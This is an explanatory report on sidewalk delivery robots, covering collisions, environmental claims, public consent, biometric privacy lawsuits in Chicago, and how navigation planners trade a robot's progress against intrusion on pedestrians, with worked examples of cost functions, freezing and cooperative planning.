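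A video shows a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused Living Streets of selectively editing the video and, by Green's account, claims that she moved into the robot's path. Green replied that dropped kerbs (curb cuts) are there for wheelchair users and that she can't avoid using them. The full video might show who moved where, but without a right-of-way rule it can't establish who should have given way. Under Pennsylvania's law, the robot would have had to yield to her whichever of them arrived first.

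Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow some kinds of remote-controlled delivery robot on public streets, according to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*.

### Do the robots replace car trips?

Operators' main public argument is that their robots take cars off the road. In Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), a Serve spokesperson said two-ton cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries (the final leg to the customer). Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, went further, saying every robot trip is "one less trip a car has to make". Starship says it makes little environmental sense to carry a 2 lb meal in a two-tonne car.

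Comparing the weights of a robot and a car is fair, but Kashani's claim is too strong. Serve's figure would imply that nine in ten robot trips replaced a car only if robots took over a random selection of deliveries, which they don't. Coco began in the West Loop, River West and Fulton Market, dense areas near downtown Chicago where a courier on a short trip is more likely to use a bicycle. In Living Streets' *Our pavements are not for sale*, a trustee of the group argues that bicycles and e-bikes already make zero-carbon delivery possible, and that tech companies' problem with them is the labor. When a robot replaces a bicycle courier, it takes up sidewalk space without removing a car from the road.

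Some robot deliveries may not replace car trips. Coco's Zach Rash said the robots would complement human drivers, not replace them, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). That reassures drivers, but it weakens the environmental case, because a delivery that no driver would have made doesn't save a car trip. Cheaper delivery could also lead people to order food they would otherwise have cooked or walked to collect.

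Delivery robots have saved little driving in Chicago. Even if each of the 30,000 miles they traveled on sidewalks in 2025 had replaced a mile of driving, the total saved would equal what two or three typical American cars cover in a year. Counting a car's route to the restaurant and back could raise that total, and a larger fleet would save more.

NJDOT BPRC cites a study in which using robots cut energy consumption by up to 42% and operating costs by up to 57%. The study appears to be a 2025 article by Klar, Arvidsson and Rudmark on how best to divide deliveries between robots and vans. Such a model can estimate what an efficient system might save, but not what kind of trip, if any, a robot carrying food across downtown Chicago replaces. The delivery platforms could help fill that gap by publishing how comparable orders traveled before the robots arrived and how many orders are new.

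### Whose agreement counts?

Even if the robots replace some car trips, the people who have to step around them didn't consent to it, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

Some people think bystanders don't need to agree to a small risk if the rules are fair. They point out that cyclists don't ask pedestrians for permission before riding past, and that a city could not function if everyone could veto every small risk. Deliveroo, which is introducing Coco's robots in Britain, has a chief executive, Miki Kuusi, who makes a related defence without mentioning consent. He says that fears are easy to come up with on paper, and that on real streets the robots "blend in".

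This argument depends on the risk being low, and nobody has the data to calculate it properly. It also depends on the rules being fair, and the comparison with bicycles does little to show that they are. Pennsylvania's state code requires anyone cycling on a sidewalk to yield to pedestrians and give an audible signal before overtaking them. A bicycle's brakes must stop it within 15 feet (4.6 m) from 15 mph (24 km/h), while the rule for robots requires brakes that can bring them to a complete stop from up to 25 mph (40 km/h) but sets no stopping distance.

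Cyclists can also fall and break a bone in a collision they cause, while a robot's operator risks only money and a damaged machine. One reason people trust cyclists to be careful therefore doesn't apply to robot operators, though that doesn't make the risk from robots unacceptable.

Others think an elected body can agree on everyone's behalf. This is how cities authorize café tables, roadworks and bus lanes. The British government's plan to let local leaders decide on trials follows the same principle. A council can hold hearings, attach conditions and withdraw permission, little of which a pedestrian can do alone, and voters can remove its members.

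How far a permit can stand in for consent depends on how the council granted the permit. Chicago's council voted about two years before the first robots arrived, when few residents could have known what they were agreeing to. The vote due before May 2027 will be a better test of consent, because residents will have lived with the robots. According to Living Streets, officials in Sheffield didn't know about the hub, so they couldn't have agreed to it on anyone's behalf. Living Streets also argues that companies deploy early because a technology already on the streets is harder to remove, and that Starship's early presence in California helped it shape the permit rules there. Children and visitors can't vote, and even a well-informed majority can vote for a convenience whose burdens fall mostly on a minority, such as wheelchair users.

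Living Streets says robots shouldn't operate without "genuine public consent", and its trustee argues that they penalize the people least able to give up space, such as wheelchair users, older people and anyone pushing a pram. In Living Streets' *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements*, Navi Sunnia of Transport for All, a disability organization, says that if robots can roam freely and disabled people can't, "we've got our priorities badly wrong!" On this view, robots should always give priority to people who gain nothing from them and can't avoid them, and robots that can't do this shouldn't be on the sidewalk.

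The weak point of this argument is that some of the people burdened by the robots also benefit from them. Most of the people with mobility disabilities in the interview study described earlier were interested in using delivery robots themselves. A ban would protect their route but take away a service that some of them want. Strict priority would avoid that choice wherever a robot can get out of the way, but it amounts to a local ban where the path is too narrow. A council that accepted the principle could therefore keep robots off sidewalks below a certain width and allow them elsewhere.

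### Cameras and people who never ordered

Delivery robots typically carry around 12 cameras, Warnes reports, so a robot may record a bystander who never touches it. An unusually direct Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, addresses part of this problem. It requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect biometric identifiers, such as scans of the shape of a face or hand.

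On October 9, 2026, lawyers filed two proposed class actions in Cook County, which includes Chicago, accusing Coco and Serve of breaking that law. According to Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*, both named plaintiffs are customers. Mitchell Breidinger received an order from a Coco robot, and Barry Schain received three from Serve robots. They allege that the robots' cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands in three dimensions when they picked up their food, and that the companies kept the data to train artificial intelligence and shared it with others.

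Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so could not have shared any. Serve says it doesn't use its sensor data to identify people and that its systems aren't designed to create biometric profiles. The dispute may depend on what the software does with the images. A robot has to detect a person ahead, but it can do that without measuring a face closely enough to recognize it later. The plaintiffs are asking for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

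The complaints also allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they meet on sidewalks. But the named plaintiffs are customers, so a court could rule on the cases without deciding whether the law covers passers-by. Because customers reach into the robot, it may scan them in much more detail than it scans people walking past. The company could also ask customers for consent in the app. It has no practical way to get written consent from everyone on a busy street, so if the law does cover passers-by, the only realistic way to comply is not to collect their biometric data.

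Cities can set rules for what robots record without waiting for the courts. Hoboken, New Jersey, used robots to survey sidewalk accessibility in summer 2026 and barred them from storing any personal information. The same rule may be too strict for delivery robots, because their video can be the best evidence an injured bystander has. A city could instead require operators to save footage from the moments around a collision or an emergency stop, give the people involved access to it, and delete all other footage quickly.

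## How much progress should a robot give up for the people around it?

Many US state laws require robots to yield to pedestrians, but engineers still have to decide how many seconds a robot should give up for each one. They do this, directly or indirectly, when they program the robot's planner. They can express the decision as weights in a cost function, as hard constraints or as a ranking of aims, and the robot may treat the same person differently under each.

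### Weights, limits and rankings

The simplest weighted cost function has two terms:

cost = T + w × I

The planner picks the option with the lowest value of T + wI, where T is the time the robot loses, in seconds, I is its intrusion on people, on whatever scale the engineers choose, and w is the weight given to intrusion. If w is 5, the robot will give up as much as five seconds to spare someone one unit of intrusion.

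Working planners usually have more terms. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested robots among 80 people using a cost function of this form:

cost = a × G + b × P + c × B

G is the square of the robot's distance from its goal, P is a penalty for entering people's personal space, B is a penalty for leaving the area where the robot may drive, and a, b and c are the weights. The planner adds up the weighted terms over the next few seconds of each possible movement, so waiting for someone adds to the total because the robot stays far from its goal.

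A hard constraint sets a limit, L, instead of a price:

minimize T, subject to I ≤ L

The planner takes the fastest option whose intrusion is no more than the limit, L. Differences in intrusion within that limit don't affect its choice, so it will pick an option that only just complies over one that bothers nobody, even to save a tenth of a second.

In a ranking, a lower aim counts only when the options tie on every higher one. If avoiding intrusion ranks above saving time, option x beats option y when:

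I(x) < I(y), or I(x) = I(y) and T(x) < T(y)

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, looking at the second letter only if the first letters match.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible ranking, called a rulebook, developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed limit might score the time a car spends above it, and a rule against hitting people might score the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. Engineers can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, or merge rules of equal rank into a weighted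 sum.

Changing the priority order of two rules can visibly change what a vehicle does. Censi and colleagues had a planner overtake a stationary car. When keeping clear of the car ranked above staying in lane, the planned path crossed the lane line to give the car more room. When they swapped the two rules, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the car.

Censi and colleagues rank human safety first and regard the other priorities as open to discussion. They argue that informed public debate, not engineers, should set the important ones, especially on safety and liability. Their illustrative ranking for a robotaxi puts comfort and progress together at the bottom, so it doesn't show how a sidewalk robot should trade one against the other.

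### One encounter on a narrow sidewalk

Suppose a robot is traveling at 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) toward a walker on a sidewalk 1.8 m wide. It can pass at full speed, which loses no time but scores 1.0 for intrusion. It can slow to 0.5 m/s for 4 m, which takes 8 seconds instead of 2.7, a loss of 5.3 seconds, and scores 0.5. Or it can wait at a wide spot until the walker has gone by, which loses 8 seconds and scores 0. The intrusion scores are invented for illustration.

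| Option | Time lost | Intrusion | Cost if w = 4 | Cost if w = 8 | Cost if w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0 s | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Slow down | 5.3 s | 0.5 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 |
| Wait at a wide spot | 8 s | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The robot passes at full speed when the weight w is below 8 and waits when w is above 8. It never slows down, because slowing removes half of the intrusion but takes two-thirds as long as waiting. At any weight where slowing would be better than passing at full speed, waiting is better still.

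An engineer who only adjusts the weight would therefore see the robot switch abruptly from passing people at full speed to stopping for them, without ever choosing to slow down. A limit of 0.5 units makes the robot slow down, because it rules out passing at full speed and slowing down is faster than stopping. But a limit can also cause an abrupt switch: lowering it to 0.49 would make the robot stop.

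Changing what the planner adds up can also make slowing down worthwhile. If the robot needed to slow for only 2 m, it would lose 2.7 seconds and would slow down for any weight between 5.3 and 10.7. Squaring the intrusion scores instead has a similar effect because it makes one large intrusion count for more than several small ones. The three options then score 1, 0.25 and 0, and the robot slows down for weights between 7.1 and 10.7. Stratton and colleagues square the personal-space term in their cost function. The gap in the table therefore comes from adding unsquared intrusion scores, and other weighted costs may not have it.

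Weights adapt to changing circumstances better than limits do. If a long line of people is coming and the robot would have to wait three minutes, a weight of 12 on intrusion makes it slow down and pass, because passing has a total penalty of 11.3, compared with 180 for waiting. A limit of 0.4 on intrusion would make it wait the full three minutes. A strict ranking of intrusion above time would do the same, even if waiting reduced intrusion by only a hundredth of a unit.

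A ranking can avoid that extreme if its top rule counts only the intrusion above a threshold, such as 0.5 units. Slowing down and waiting then both score 0 on that rule, so the robot chooses the faster option, which is slowing down. This gives the same result as the hard limit whenever some option complies. But if someone steps out of a doorway and every option intrudes by at least 0.7 units, the hard limit rules out every option, while the ranking still lets the robot choose the one at 0.7. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out any concept of an infeasible outcome because a vehicle on the road has to do something even when all its options are bad.

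The numbers also depend on who is coming. On this sidewalk, a wheelchair user has a smaller gap beside the robot than a walker does, so the engineers might count passing a wheelchair user as twice as intrusive as passing a walker. The robot would then wait for wheelchair users at any weight above 4. At a weight of 6, it would wait for them but pass walkers at full speed, if its software could tell the two apart.

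A few seconds per person can add up for the operator. A robot that waited 8 seconds for each of the 30 people it met on narrow stretches during a delivery would lose four minutes, or 48 minutes a day over 12 deliveries. A city council could reasonably ask an operator what weight or limit it uses, but would learn little from the answer without the formula for intrusion, since doubling every intrusion score and halving the weight leaves the robot's behavior unchanged.

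### Why a cautious robot freezes

A planner with a strict limit on how close the robot may come to people can run out of permitted movements. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest case in *Frozone*. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from everyone, and a row of people stands across its path, each less than 1 m from the next. The robot cannot pass between any two of them without coming within 0.5 m of at least one, so once it comes up to the row, the planner rejects every forward movement.

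Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, though the robot doesn't always stand still. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) includes in the problem robots that swing back and forth between two directions without getting anywhere. This can be worse for a bystander than a clean stop, because it is harder to tell which side to pass on.

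Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, examined freezing in crowds whose movements the robot can't predict with certainty. One possible cause is the uncertainty itself. A planner might predict a person's position to within 10 cm half a second ahead, but only to within a meter or two four seconds ahead. If it keeps clear of everywhere each person might go, a few people can block the whole path. Better prediction would shrink the areas the robot has to avoid, and many researchers tried to unfreeze robots that way.

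Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets out in full why this isn't enough. Imagine that the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. Its task is then to find the robot path r with the lowest cost, given the paths p₁ to pₙ of n people:

lowest cost = minimum over r of c(r, p₁, …, pₙ)

The function c adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for colliding with anyone. The people's paths are fixed, so the robot can use only the space they leave. Each extra person can only reduce that space, and in a small enough area with enough people, no free path remains. Restoring the uncertainty about people's paths leaves even less free space, because each person might then be in more places.

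The argument depends on "perfect prediction" meaning that the planner is given the paths people will take and treats those paths as fixed, whatever the robot does. But people adjust to one another. Suppose two friends, each 0.5 m wide, are walking side by side down the 1.8 m sidewalk, 0.2 m apart and 0.1 m from the edge. They leave 0.5 m, which is too narrow for a robot 0.6 m wide. A planner that assumes they will stay side by side will find no way through. A person coming the other way would keep walking, because one of the friends would probably drop back.

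Trautman saw the same failure in a real robot. When people walked shoulder to shoulder, the robot went all the way around them, even though they were willing to let it through. In one cafeteria run, it hit a wall while trying to make way.

The proof applies to dense crowds, but most sidewalks are not densely crowded. Trautman's experiments reached nearly one person per square meter. The busiest path that Gehrke and colleagues filmed in Arizona had about one person per 30 square meters, assuming people walked at 5 km/h. A delivery robot will therefore seldom meet a crowd as dense as the one in the cafeteria. It can still freeze on a sidewalk so narrow that two people fill its width.

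A robot that freezes can also block people, and many planners don't account for this. Limits on how close a robot may drive to people usually don't apply once it has stopped, so stopping seems to comply even when the robot is in someone's way. If engineers scored blocking as intrusion too, the planner would favor stopping places where the robot is less in the way.

### Planners that expect people to make room

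Trautman's remedy is to predict people's paths and plan the robot's path together, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts by giving each person a range of likely paths, based on how they have moved so far and where they may be heading. It does the same for the robot. It then considers combinations of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, and marks down any combination in which two of them come close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the combination's probability by:

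1 − α × e^(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how far apart they need to be, and α, which is just below 1, sets how severe the penalty is. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at 3h. The planner looks for the most probable combination, the robot carries out its own part, and the planner starts again when new observations arrive.

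For the two friends, a combination in which they stay side by side while the robot drives into them gets a probability near zero. One in which a friend drops back and the robot keeps to its edge gets a much higher probability. The robot therefore keeps moving slowly forward, and its movement gives the friends a reason to make room.

Trautman considered a simpler method that assumes people will get out of the way of whatever path the robot chooses. He rejected it because it would create an "obnoxious robot", and possibly a dangerous one. In the joint method, the robot also gives way. If someone keeps coming, the observations increasingly outweigh the assumption that they will move aside, and the robot goes around them.

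He tested the method in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, the version that allowed for people having several possible destinations did about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements but not their cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which reacted to people's positions without modeling cooperation, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square meter.

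This is good evidence that expecting people to cooperate can make a robot safer as well as faster, because a robot that doesn't expect it may make wild detours. But the evidence comes from a single dining hall, where overhead cameras tracked everyone. A delivery robot has to rely on its own sensors, and the person whose movements it most needs to predict may be hidden behind someone else. The safety figures count the robot's errors, so they don't show how far diners moved to let it through.

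Later planners represent cooperation differently. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, objected that Trautman's penalty, a formula written by hand, might produce movements unlike those of real pedestrians, so they trained their model on recordings of people. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Move Beyond Trajectories*, added an estimate of each person's flexibility, meaning how far that person is willing to move. Flexibility changes during the encounter. Someone who has already stepped well aside may not be willing to go further, so the robot should expect less from them.

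Frozone, by contrast, is designed to avoid freezing without assuming that people will cooperate. It identifies pedestrians whose movement could box the robot in, predicts where they will soon be, draws a boundary around those positions and steers the robot away before it gets there. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report that this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods in difficult indoor scenes. They designed it only for crowds of up to about one person per square meter, and accept that beyond a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing unless people help. A narrow sidewalk may leave no room to steer away, but a robot could apply the same idea by waiting at a wide spot before it enters the narrow part.

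### The people who make the room

The main objection to cooperative planners is that they rely on bystanders to do part of the robot's work. If the robot moves forward because it expects one of the friends to drop back, it depends on a favor from someone who gets nothing in return. State laws that require robots to yield put more of the effort of making way on the robot, while a planner that treats the robot as just another pedestrian may divide it equally.

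Bystanders already make room for robots that have no cooperative planner. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied delivery robots on streets and concluded that the robots are in effect "granted passage" by the practical work of the people there. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) relays the concern that people who help robots stuck in snow, as some did in Tallinn, are providing free labor. Stepping aside takes much less effort than helping a stuck robot, but far more people have to do it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) notes that service robots also rely on workers the public rarely sees, such as those who maintain and supervise them. Unlike the pedestrians, these workers are paid by the operator.

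For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded this kind of accommodation in six hours of video of two cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, a robot stopped in front of a couple and a mother with a child, although it would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. The people stopped too, and for a few seconds nobody could tell whether the robot was letting them pass or was stuck. When they started to walk around it, the robot set off again, into the path of the mother and child. She had to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

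In another clip, a robot headed for the gap between the first and second of three people waiting at a café. They moved apart to let it through, but it stopped and wiggled from side to side. The second person made even more room. Eventually the robot turned away from the gap and went around the far end of the line, where the third person had to step out of its way too.

Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed such troubles clearly, so the clips can't show how often these happen. The robots were cleaning floors, and one was chest-high, much larger than a typical delivery robot. The clips do show that people's cooperation can be wasted. The people at the café would have had to do less for a robot whose planner treated a step to the side as an offer of space, and used it promptly, than for one whose planner ignored them.

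A planner that learned how much room people make from video of students on foot would overestimate how much room wheelchair users can make, because they can't move aside as easily. Flexibility, as Sun and colleagues define it, could account for this if the planner set it low by default and raised it only after a person had begun to move aside.

### What if people take advantage?

Some researchers have the opposite worry, that if everyone learns a robot always stops, people may walk in front of it whenever they like and it will get nowhere. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call this the freezing robot problem too. Trautman's robot freezes because it underestimates how willing people are to make room, but this one freezes because people have no reason to make room for it.

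Under the Sequential Chicken model, a vehicle should sometimes refuse to yield. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point and repeatedly choose between fast and slow. Slowing down loses time, but if neither slows, both incur a penalty, measured in seconds of lost time. The best strategy for each is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. The vehicle's small chance of carrying on gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian might be enough of a penalty, without a collision.

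They tested this with a small self-driving vehicle carrying a safety operator, and 27 volunteers who each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the volunteers had to take small steps, one per floor tile. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian won 57% of the time. The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best with a penalty of 3 seconds, meaning they behaved as if ending up in the same spot as the vehicle were no worse than losing three seconds.

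That figure is far too low for a real collision, as Soni and Fox acknowledge. The volunteers knew the vehicle was slow and the operator could stop it. The figure may partly reflect discomfort at a near miss, but the experiment can't separate that from aversion to a collision. It also had no vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show whether people would exploit one. The best hint that they might comes from three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The volunteers involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

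There is little evidence that people exploit robots on real sidewalks. It comes mainly from six people in Yu and colleagues' TikTok videos who tested a robot by stepping in front of it. Most people gain little from stopping a robot, and each stop delays it by a few seconds. A group of children who keep blocking a robot for fun could delay it much longer, but an operator could send it another way.

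The proposed threat would also make bystanders uneasy on purpose. A driver who edges forward at a crossing does something similar, but pedestrians on a sidewalk haven't entered a vehicle's space. The threat would conflict with any law that requires the robot to yield. It would work least well on people who can't see the robot or can't move away quickly, and they would suffer the penalty without a real choice. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) asked whether an algorithm could encourage people to cooperate with a robot. A robot can do this without a threat by moving early and clearly to one side.

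### Measuring both sides of the trade

A January 2026 study by Stratton and colleagues is unusual in measuring what robots and people each gained and lost. Pairs of volunteers built towers of colored blocks at tables around a square 3.5 m across, while a robot drove between the same tables. The researchers ran 20 sessions at the University of Michigan with a slim 24.5 kg robot and 20 in Toulouse, France, with a bulky 227 kg one. Both robots moved at up to 0.3 m/s.

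Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how the planner predicted people's movements. One version ignored people. Another assumed they would stand still, and a third assumed they would keep the same speed and direction. The other two allowed for cooperation. One of these used a model trained on recorded pedestrians, and the other, CoHAN, planned paths for the people and the robot together. The researchers measured productivity as goals reached per second, for people and robot separately and combined, and asked the volunteers about discomfort and workload after each trial.

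More accurate predictions didn't make anyone more productive. The average distance between the predictions and where people actually went ranged from 0.93 m to 1.51 m. Lower error went with slightly lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole, and had no clear relationship with discomfort. Assuming that people keep a constant speed and direction gave the lowest average error at both sites. One reason average error is so uninformative is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. A prediction that underestimates someone's speed may send the robot across in front of them, while another that is wrong by the same distance may do no harm.

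The version that ignored people reached the most goals. The team was also more productive with it than with either cooperative version. People moved most smoothly around it, and some found it more predictable. But it caused more discomfort than the version trained on recorded pedestrians, which drew the most favorable comments. A company that measured only productivity could conclude that its robot should ignore people. People can easily keep out of the way of such a robot at 0.3 m/s, but it would be dangerous at the speed of a delivery robot.

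People took less direct paths around CoHAN than around any other version, and it caused more discomfort than the version that assumed people would stand still or the one that assumed they would keep going as they were. Stratton and colleagues think the problem was CoHAN's assumption that people would cooperate as much as the robot. They calculated how much each party's movements helped to avoid a coming collision, with negative scores for movements that made it worse. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04, so on average people moved slightly further into its way.

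This seems to contradict the observations in Arizona and West Hollywood, where pedestrians often moved out of the robots' way, but the situations were very different. The volunteers had a task to finish next to a very slow robot, and in Michigan they often reached around it to place a block. A pedestrian meeting a faster robot on a path has more reason to step aside. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, although the two sites also differed in culture and in the volunteers' ages. Whatever the explanation, a planner shouldn't assume that people will contribute a fixed share of the cooperation.

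The small robot also got stuck near the tables, where it repeatedly kept people from reaching their blocks. Giving up progress didn't help them, because the robot was in the space they needed.

Other results showed a more direct conflict between the robot's interests and people's. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took a less direct path. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they felt more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. These are correlations, and the volunteers were all under 40 and mostly familiar with robots, so the results can't establish how much progress a robot should give up on a city sidewalk. They do suggest that a robot can benefit the people near it by taking a longer route, though it loses time.

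## Can consideration for others be written as rules?

Engineers can build consideration for bystanders into a robot's planner by writing encoded norms (social or legal rules such as "keep 1 m from people") or by training a learned policy on data. A strong argument for written rules is that people outside the company can examine them. If a rule lets the robot pass a wheelchair at 5 km/h, disabled residents can read it and argue for 3 km/h. The city can compare it with the permit, and an inspector can test it with a wheelchair and a speed gun. If a robot then passes a wheelchair too fast, engineers know to check whether its software missed the wheelchair or failed to apply the rule.

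A written rule also gives the same result for the same inputs. It treats everyone alike unless engineers write in a distinction. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) describes planners in which the space around a person depends on gender, emotion or whether the person is a stranger. A gender rule would be hard to defend on a sidewalk, but someone reading the code could find it and demand its removal.

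Written rules work especially well for norms that are pure conventions. Francis and colleagues give the example of driving on the left or the right. Neither side is better in itself, so optimization cannot choose between them, but an engineer can write the local convention in one line.

### Treating people as if forces pushed them

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described people on foot as if forces were pushing them around. The forces represent motivations, not physical contact. One of them pulls a person toward their goal:

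F = (v₀e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the speed the person wants, e is the direction of the goal, v is the person's actual velocity and τ sets how quickly they correct the difference. In the simulations, the average desired speed was 1.34 m/s and τ was 0.5 seconds, so someone standing still would initially accelerate at 2.7 m/s².

Other people push back, with a force that falls off exponentially with distance. With Helbing and Molnár's settings, the push from a person standing still is:

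F = 7 × e^(−d/0.3)

The result is in m/s², and d is the distance between the two people's centers in meters. The push is 1.3 m/s² at half a meter and 0.25 m/s² at one meter. If the other person is walking, the zone stretches into an ellipse along their direction of travel, because people leave room for each other's next step. Walls also push, and anything outside a 200-degree field of view counts half as much. The model adds up all the forces to find how each person speeds up, slows down or turns. It can also include small random variations to settle ties, such as which side to pass on.

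The simulated crowds behaved in familiar ways. On a walkway 10 m wide, people going in the same direction formed lanes. At a narrow door, two opposing groups took turns. Once one person got through, others from the same group followed until pressure from the far side stopped them. Helbing and Molnár hadn't programmed either pattern, so a few simple formulas can produce orderly behavior without specifying it.

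Engineers can use the model to predict how people will move or, as in the Taiwanese comfort experiments, to steer the robot. Its weakness as a steering rule is that one force can outweigh another. If someone is standing directly in the robot's way, the push away from them balances the pull of the goal only when the centers of the robot and the person are 0.29 m apart, and by then the robot would have hit them. The simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance from each other, but an engineer who wants to guarantee a gap has to add a hard constraint.

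### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, divides the work of avoiding a collision between the two parties. The robot first works out which combinations of its own velocity and the other party's would make them collide within a few seconds. If they are on course to collide, it finds u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent it. The robot then makes half of that change and assumes that the other party will make the other half. Its new velocity, v, must satisfy:

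(v − (v_R + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

Here v_R is the robot's current velocity and n is the direction of the change. Each nearby person adds another such condition, and the robot chooses the permitted velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

For example, suppose a robot and a walker are 6 m apart, heading straight at each other and closing at 3 m/s. They will meet in two seconds, and their centers must be 0.55 m apart sideways for them to miss each other. They therefore need to move apart sideways at about 0.28 m/s, so ORCA has the robot move at half that speed, 0.14 m/s, on the assumption that the walker will do the same. If each made the whole correction, both might find the way clear, turn back to their original course and have to swerve again.

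A walker looking at her phone doesn't know that the robot is programmed to leave half of the avoiding to her. If she keeps going straight, the robot takes on half of what remains each time it recalculates. Its sideways speed rises to 0.21 m/s, then 0.24 m/s, and soon it is doing nearly all the avoiding, so she is in little danger if it has room and tracks her accurately. But an equal split is hard to reconcile with state laws that require robots to yield. An engineer could program the robot to do all the avoiding, though it might then overcorrect when the person moves too.

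ORCA can also predict what people will do. *SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner that assumes each person follows ORCA, so it can account for their reactions before the robot moves. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a robot using this planner drove nearly 7 km in two hours, indoors and outdoors, in places new to it. This is a useful test outside the laboratory, but the distance alone doesn't show how far people moved out of the robot's way.

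### A zone of cost around each person

Many planners use a map on which every spot has a cost, and look for a cheap route across it. Engineers can add a layer that raises the cost around each person. ROS's *Social Navigation Layers* is a free example for ROS, an open-source toolkit for programming robots. The source code that ROS publishes contains this formula:

cost = A × e^−(x²/2a + y²/2b)

A is the cost at the person's position, x and y are distances along and across their direction of travel, and a and b set how far the zone spreads. The zone is round when the person is standing still and stretches forward when they walk. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) describes egg-shaped zones, which leave the most room in front of a person. Some planners treat the edge of the zone as a hard boundary.

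Anyone can read these settings, but predicting what the robot will do with them is harder. Suppose a person stands directly in a robot's path in an open square. Each meter of travel carries a penalty of 1 unit, plus whatever the zone adds, and a and b are both 1 m². The planner keeps the robot's center at least 0.55 m from the person's. To get past, the robot moves straight to one side, drives forward and moves back to its original line.

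If A is 1.3 units per meter, the robot passes as close as the planner allows, almost brushing the person. If A is 1.5, it passes 1.4 m away. No value of A makes it pass at 0.9 m, because whenever 0.9 m is better than brushing past, going farther out is better still. Someone could therefore read every number in the planner and still be surprised by what the robot does, so publishing the rules doesn't remove the need to test them.

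### Turning a sentence into a formula

Temporal logic is a way of writing exact statements about what must happen over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain its main operators, which include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". With them, an engineer can translate a sentence such as "if a person is in the doorway, wait until it is clear". Let p mean that a person is in the doorway and w that the robot is waiting. The symbol ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A literal translation is:

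G (p ⇒ (w U ¬p))

At every moment, if someone is in the doorway, the robot must wait until nobody is. But by the exact definition of U, the event after "until" has to happen at some point. If two friends settle in the doorway and never leave, the formula is false even though the robot waited perfectly. A better version makes no demand on the people:

G (p ⇒ w)

The engineer still has to define waiting. If it means standing still, a robot that is halfway through when someone steps into the doorway must stop there and block it. If it means staying at least 1.5 m from the doorway, the rule becomes:

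G (p ⇒ d ≥ 1.5)

Here d is the robot's distance from the doorway in meters. Signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities such as d, also gives each trip a score for how well it met the rule. If p is either true or false, the score is the smallest value of d − 1.5 while someone was in the doorway. A robot that came no closer than 1.7 m scores +0.2, and one that came to 1.2 m scores −0.3. A city could run this check on the logs of thousands of trips. The check would also flag robots that were already in the doorway when someone arrived, so the rule needs an exception that lets them finish crossing.

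The same formula can control the robot as it drives. Tumova and colleagues describe control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach a forbidden region. In a simple version for this rule, the robot's speed toward an occupied doorway can't exceed (d − 1.5) m/s. The limit is 1 m/s when the robot is 1 m from the forbidden region and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away, so it slows smoothly instead of braking at the boundary.

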